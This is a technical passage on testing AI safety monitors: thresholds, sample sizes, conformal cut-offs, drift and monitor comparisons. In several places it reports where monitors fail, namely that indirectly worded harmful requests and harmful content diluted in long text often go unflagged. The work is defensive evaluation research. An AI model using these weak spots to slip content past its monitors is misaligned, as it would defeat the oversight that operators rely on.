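*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested explicitness this way, using 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Seven monitors checked the requests, each with its cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows five of the monitors. Its last column covers only the 340 indirect requests that the target model, Gemma 4 31B, answered at least once in eight attempts.

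| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Indirect, answered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 21% |

Of these five monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard would rank last in a test with only blunt requests and first in one with only indirect requests. The three versions have no numerical scale, so they can't give a precise threshold. Karne also measured only whether each monitor raised a flag, not whether it could name the harm.

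Dilution can be measured numerically. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful sentences into harmless ones and asked three small language models to list the harmful ones. When they added harmless text but kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, yet the number they listed stayed close to the true number. The models were better at estimating the amount of harm than at locating it, but this doesn't show a gap between detecting harm and naming its type.

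None of these experiments measures both thresholds for a safety monitor. A tester could do so by adapting the two-by-two forced-choice method from vision research. This is a proposal:

1. Write pairs of transcripts that match except for one step, which is unsafe in one transcript and harmless in the other. Surround the step with different amounts of ordinary text.
2. Count detection as correct if the monitor gives the unsafe transcript the higher danger score.
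3. Count naming as correct if the classifier scores the true type above one alternative, such as a leak above a breach. Repeat this for every pair of types.
4. Plot both accuracies against the amount of dilution, fit a curve to each, and read off where each reaches 75%.

As in the vision experiments, neither accuracy measure depends on an alarm cut-off. This avoids a weakness in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which defines a model's threshold as the contrast at which it detects a pattern half the time. A model more inclined to answer "yes" would reach 50% at a lower contrast without being any more sensitive to the pattern.

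Suppose a monitor detects unsafe content with 75% accuracy when one sentence in 400 is unsafe, but names its type with 75% accuracy only when one in 100 is. Naming then requires unsafe content to be four times as concentrated as detection does. With 200 pairs at each level of dilution, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. *ALINE* (2025) describes a method for choosing experimental trials that concentrates them near the estimated threshold when the threshold and the steepness of the curve matter most.

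The harmless transcripts must vary in the same way as the unsafe ones. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness, and it caught 98% of a held-out set of indirect requests that Gemma had answered. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to associate indirectness with harm. Adding harmless training requests at all three levels cut this to 1.1%, and the hit rate was still 89%.

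### How many cases a test needs

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent safe cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. No false alarms in 6,000 safe cases therefore supports a rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. With one false alarm, the same claim requires about 9,500 cases, and with two, about 12,600.

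Good monitors can easily fail such a test. A monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.05% has only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 cases without a false alarm. To have an 80% chance, its actual rate must be about 0.004%.

Many public tests are far too small for this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors on hit rate, false alarms, delay and cost. Its test of harmful requests has 300 harmless prompts, so even a result of no false alarms would support only the claim that the true rate is below 1%. It has 100 prompts for each type of harm, so a measured hit rate of 50% on one type would have a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%.

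Cases also have to be independent. One of Gao's tests produced 2,237 scored moments as agents worked in a web browser, but its calibration data came from only 23 independent safe tasks, fewer than the 29 needed to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate.

The company assistant's operator can get plenty of safe cases from ordinary traffic. But the base rate of unsafe exchanges is 1 in 100,000, so a random sample of 6,000 would probably contain none. Finding 100 unsafe exchanges would mean reading a whole day's traffic, so testers usually have to write or collect them. They can then estimate precision in real use by assuming a base rate, as *SITO* (2026) does for rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

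Measuring label accuracy on missed cases requires the largest samples, because a good detector misses few cases. If a monitor catches 95% of unsafe cases, it takes about 2,000 unsafe test cases to get 100 misses. Monitor B's 50% label accuracy on missed cases came from ten misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to choose a cut-off that keeps false alarms below a chosen limit. Their CRC Monitor, named after a method called conformal risk control, scores a conversation after each step and raises an alarm as soon as the score looks bad enough. To set the cut-off, the operator runs the monitor on n safe conversations and counts how many it flags, k. The operator then picks the most sensitive cut-off for which:

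(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the allowed false-alarm rate

The added 1 in the numerator accounts for a possible false alarm on the next safe conversation. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, the cut-off may flag up to nine of them. A limit of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 safe conversations, even if the monitor flags none.

That is fewer than the 6,000 from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can still give too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the false alarm rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

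When data are scarce, stricter guarantees against false alarms make monitors miss more real cases. Gao had 69 independent safe cases for setting cut-offs on a test of high-stakes conversations. To certify with 95% confidence that a monitor would flag at most 5% of safe inputs, the cut-off had to be as high as the highest score among those cases. On new data, the best monitor flagged only 0.7% of safe inputs, well below the limit, but caught only 64% of high-stakes ones.

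A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, reports that CRC Monitor, with a 20% limit, caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset but 32% of harmful conversations in another. If its false-alarm rate in the second dataset reached the limit, its d′ there was about 0.4. The method can limit misses instead, but a weak score will then produce many false alarms.

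The same arithmetic could work for both parts of a separated monitor. An operator could set one cut-off to limit the presence detector's false alarms, then a second to limit the share of true flags that get a wrong name. Raising the second cut-off makes the classifier withhold more labels, which cannot increase the number of wrong ones. For a classifier bank, the operator would need to move all the cut-offs together and apply the limit to the bank as a whole.

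All these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, cut-offs meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20%. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high.

Operators can watch for changes in traffic, but this is also unreliable. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a program that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with older ones. It detected 87% of artificial shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. But most of these shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a bigger change than most operators would see. On varied traffic, the program's false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it.

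Leong also tried to repair the calibration by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. This failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. The program that compared old and new traffic could tell them apart perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimal weight instead of favoring the ones closest to the new traffic. The safer response to a detected shift is to label some of the new traffic and set the cut-off again.

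### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare a separated monitor with a combined one. The separated monitor runs a presence detector and then a category classifier. The combined monitor is a single classifier that flags exchanges based on the total probability of harm. The design below is also a proposal.

Both monitors should start from the same language model, learn from the same examples, and use the same average computation per exchange, including the category classifier's work on flagged exchanges. A missing answer should count as a failure, which software would hide if it treated a blank as "safe". Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors gave no valid scores when limited to 16 tokens, because they used up the limit before answering.

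The tester should set both monitors' cut-offs on one collection of safe exchanges and check them on another. Flags from either monitor should then trigger the same responses, so that any difference in harm comes from the monitors.

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues propose measuring the harm a monitor prevents, the harm that remains, and the useful work lost to its interventions. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulations for self-driving cars and drones that replay the same scenario with and without the monitor. Alfano and colleagues did something similar for their cyber probe by replaying attacks on a language model. The attacks' estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, if every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked.

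The harm a monitor avoids can differ greatly from its hit rate because catching a request that the model would have refused prevents little harm. All seven of Karne's monitors were better at catching requests that Gemma refused than requests it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused indirect requests but only 4% of the answered ones.

We can calculate the harm avoided by monitors A and B using the losses from the earlier two-team example. The loss is 100 for a correctly named exchange, 1,000 for a wrongly named leak, and 500 for a wrongly named breach. We also assume that the loss for a missed exchange is 2,000 and that each monitor's wrong labels are split evenly between the two types. Without a monitor, the total loss from the 200 unsafe exchanges would be 400,000.

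| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | 278,500 | 328,500 |
| Extra loss avoided if every label were right | 6,500 | 32,500 |
| Extra loss avoided if it missed nothing | 92,800 | 17,300 |

Monitor B does better because a miss costs more than a wrong label. If a miss cost 750, the same as the average wrong label here, the two monitors would tie. The bottom rows show that Monitor A needs a better presence detector, while Monitor B would gain more from a better category classifier.

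Both monitors check the same exchanges, so the tester can compare their hit rates using only the unsafe exchanges that one caught and the other missed. Suppose the separated monitor alone catches 40 and the combined monitor alone catches 20. McNemar's test, which *BanglaShield* (2026) uses to compare a safety classifier's answers to different versions of the same prompt, gives (|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20), or 6.0. If the monitors were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence that the separated one detects more. The tester should also train each design several times, because one lucky training run could produce the same result.
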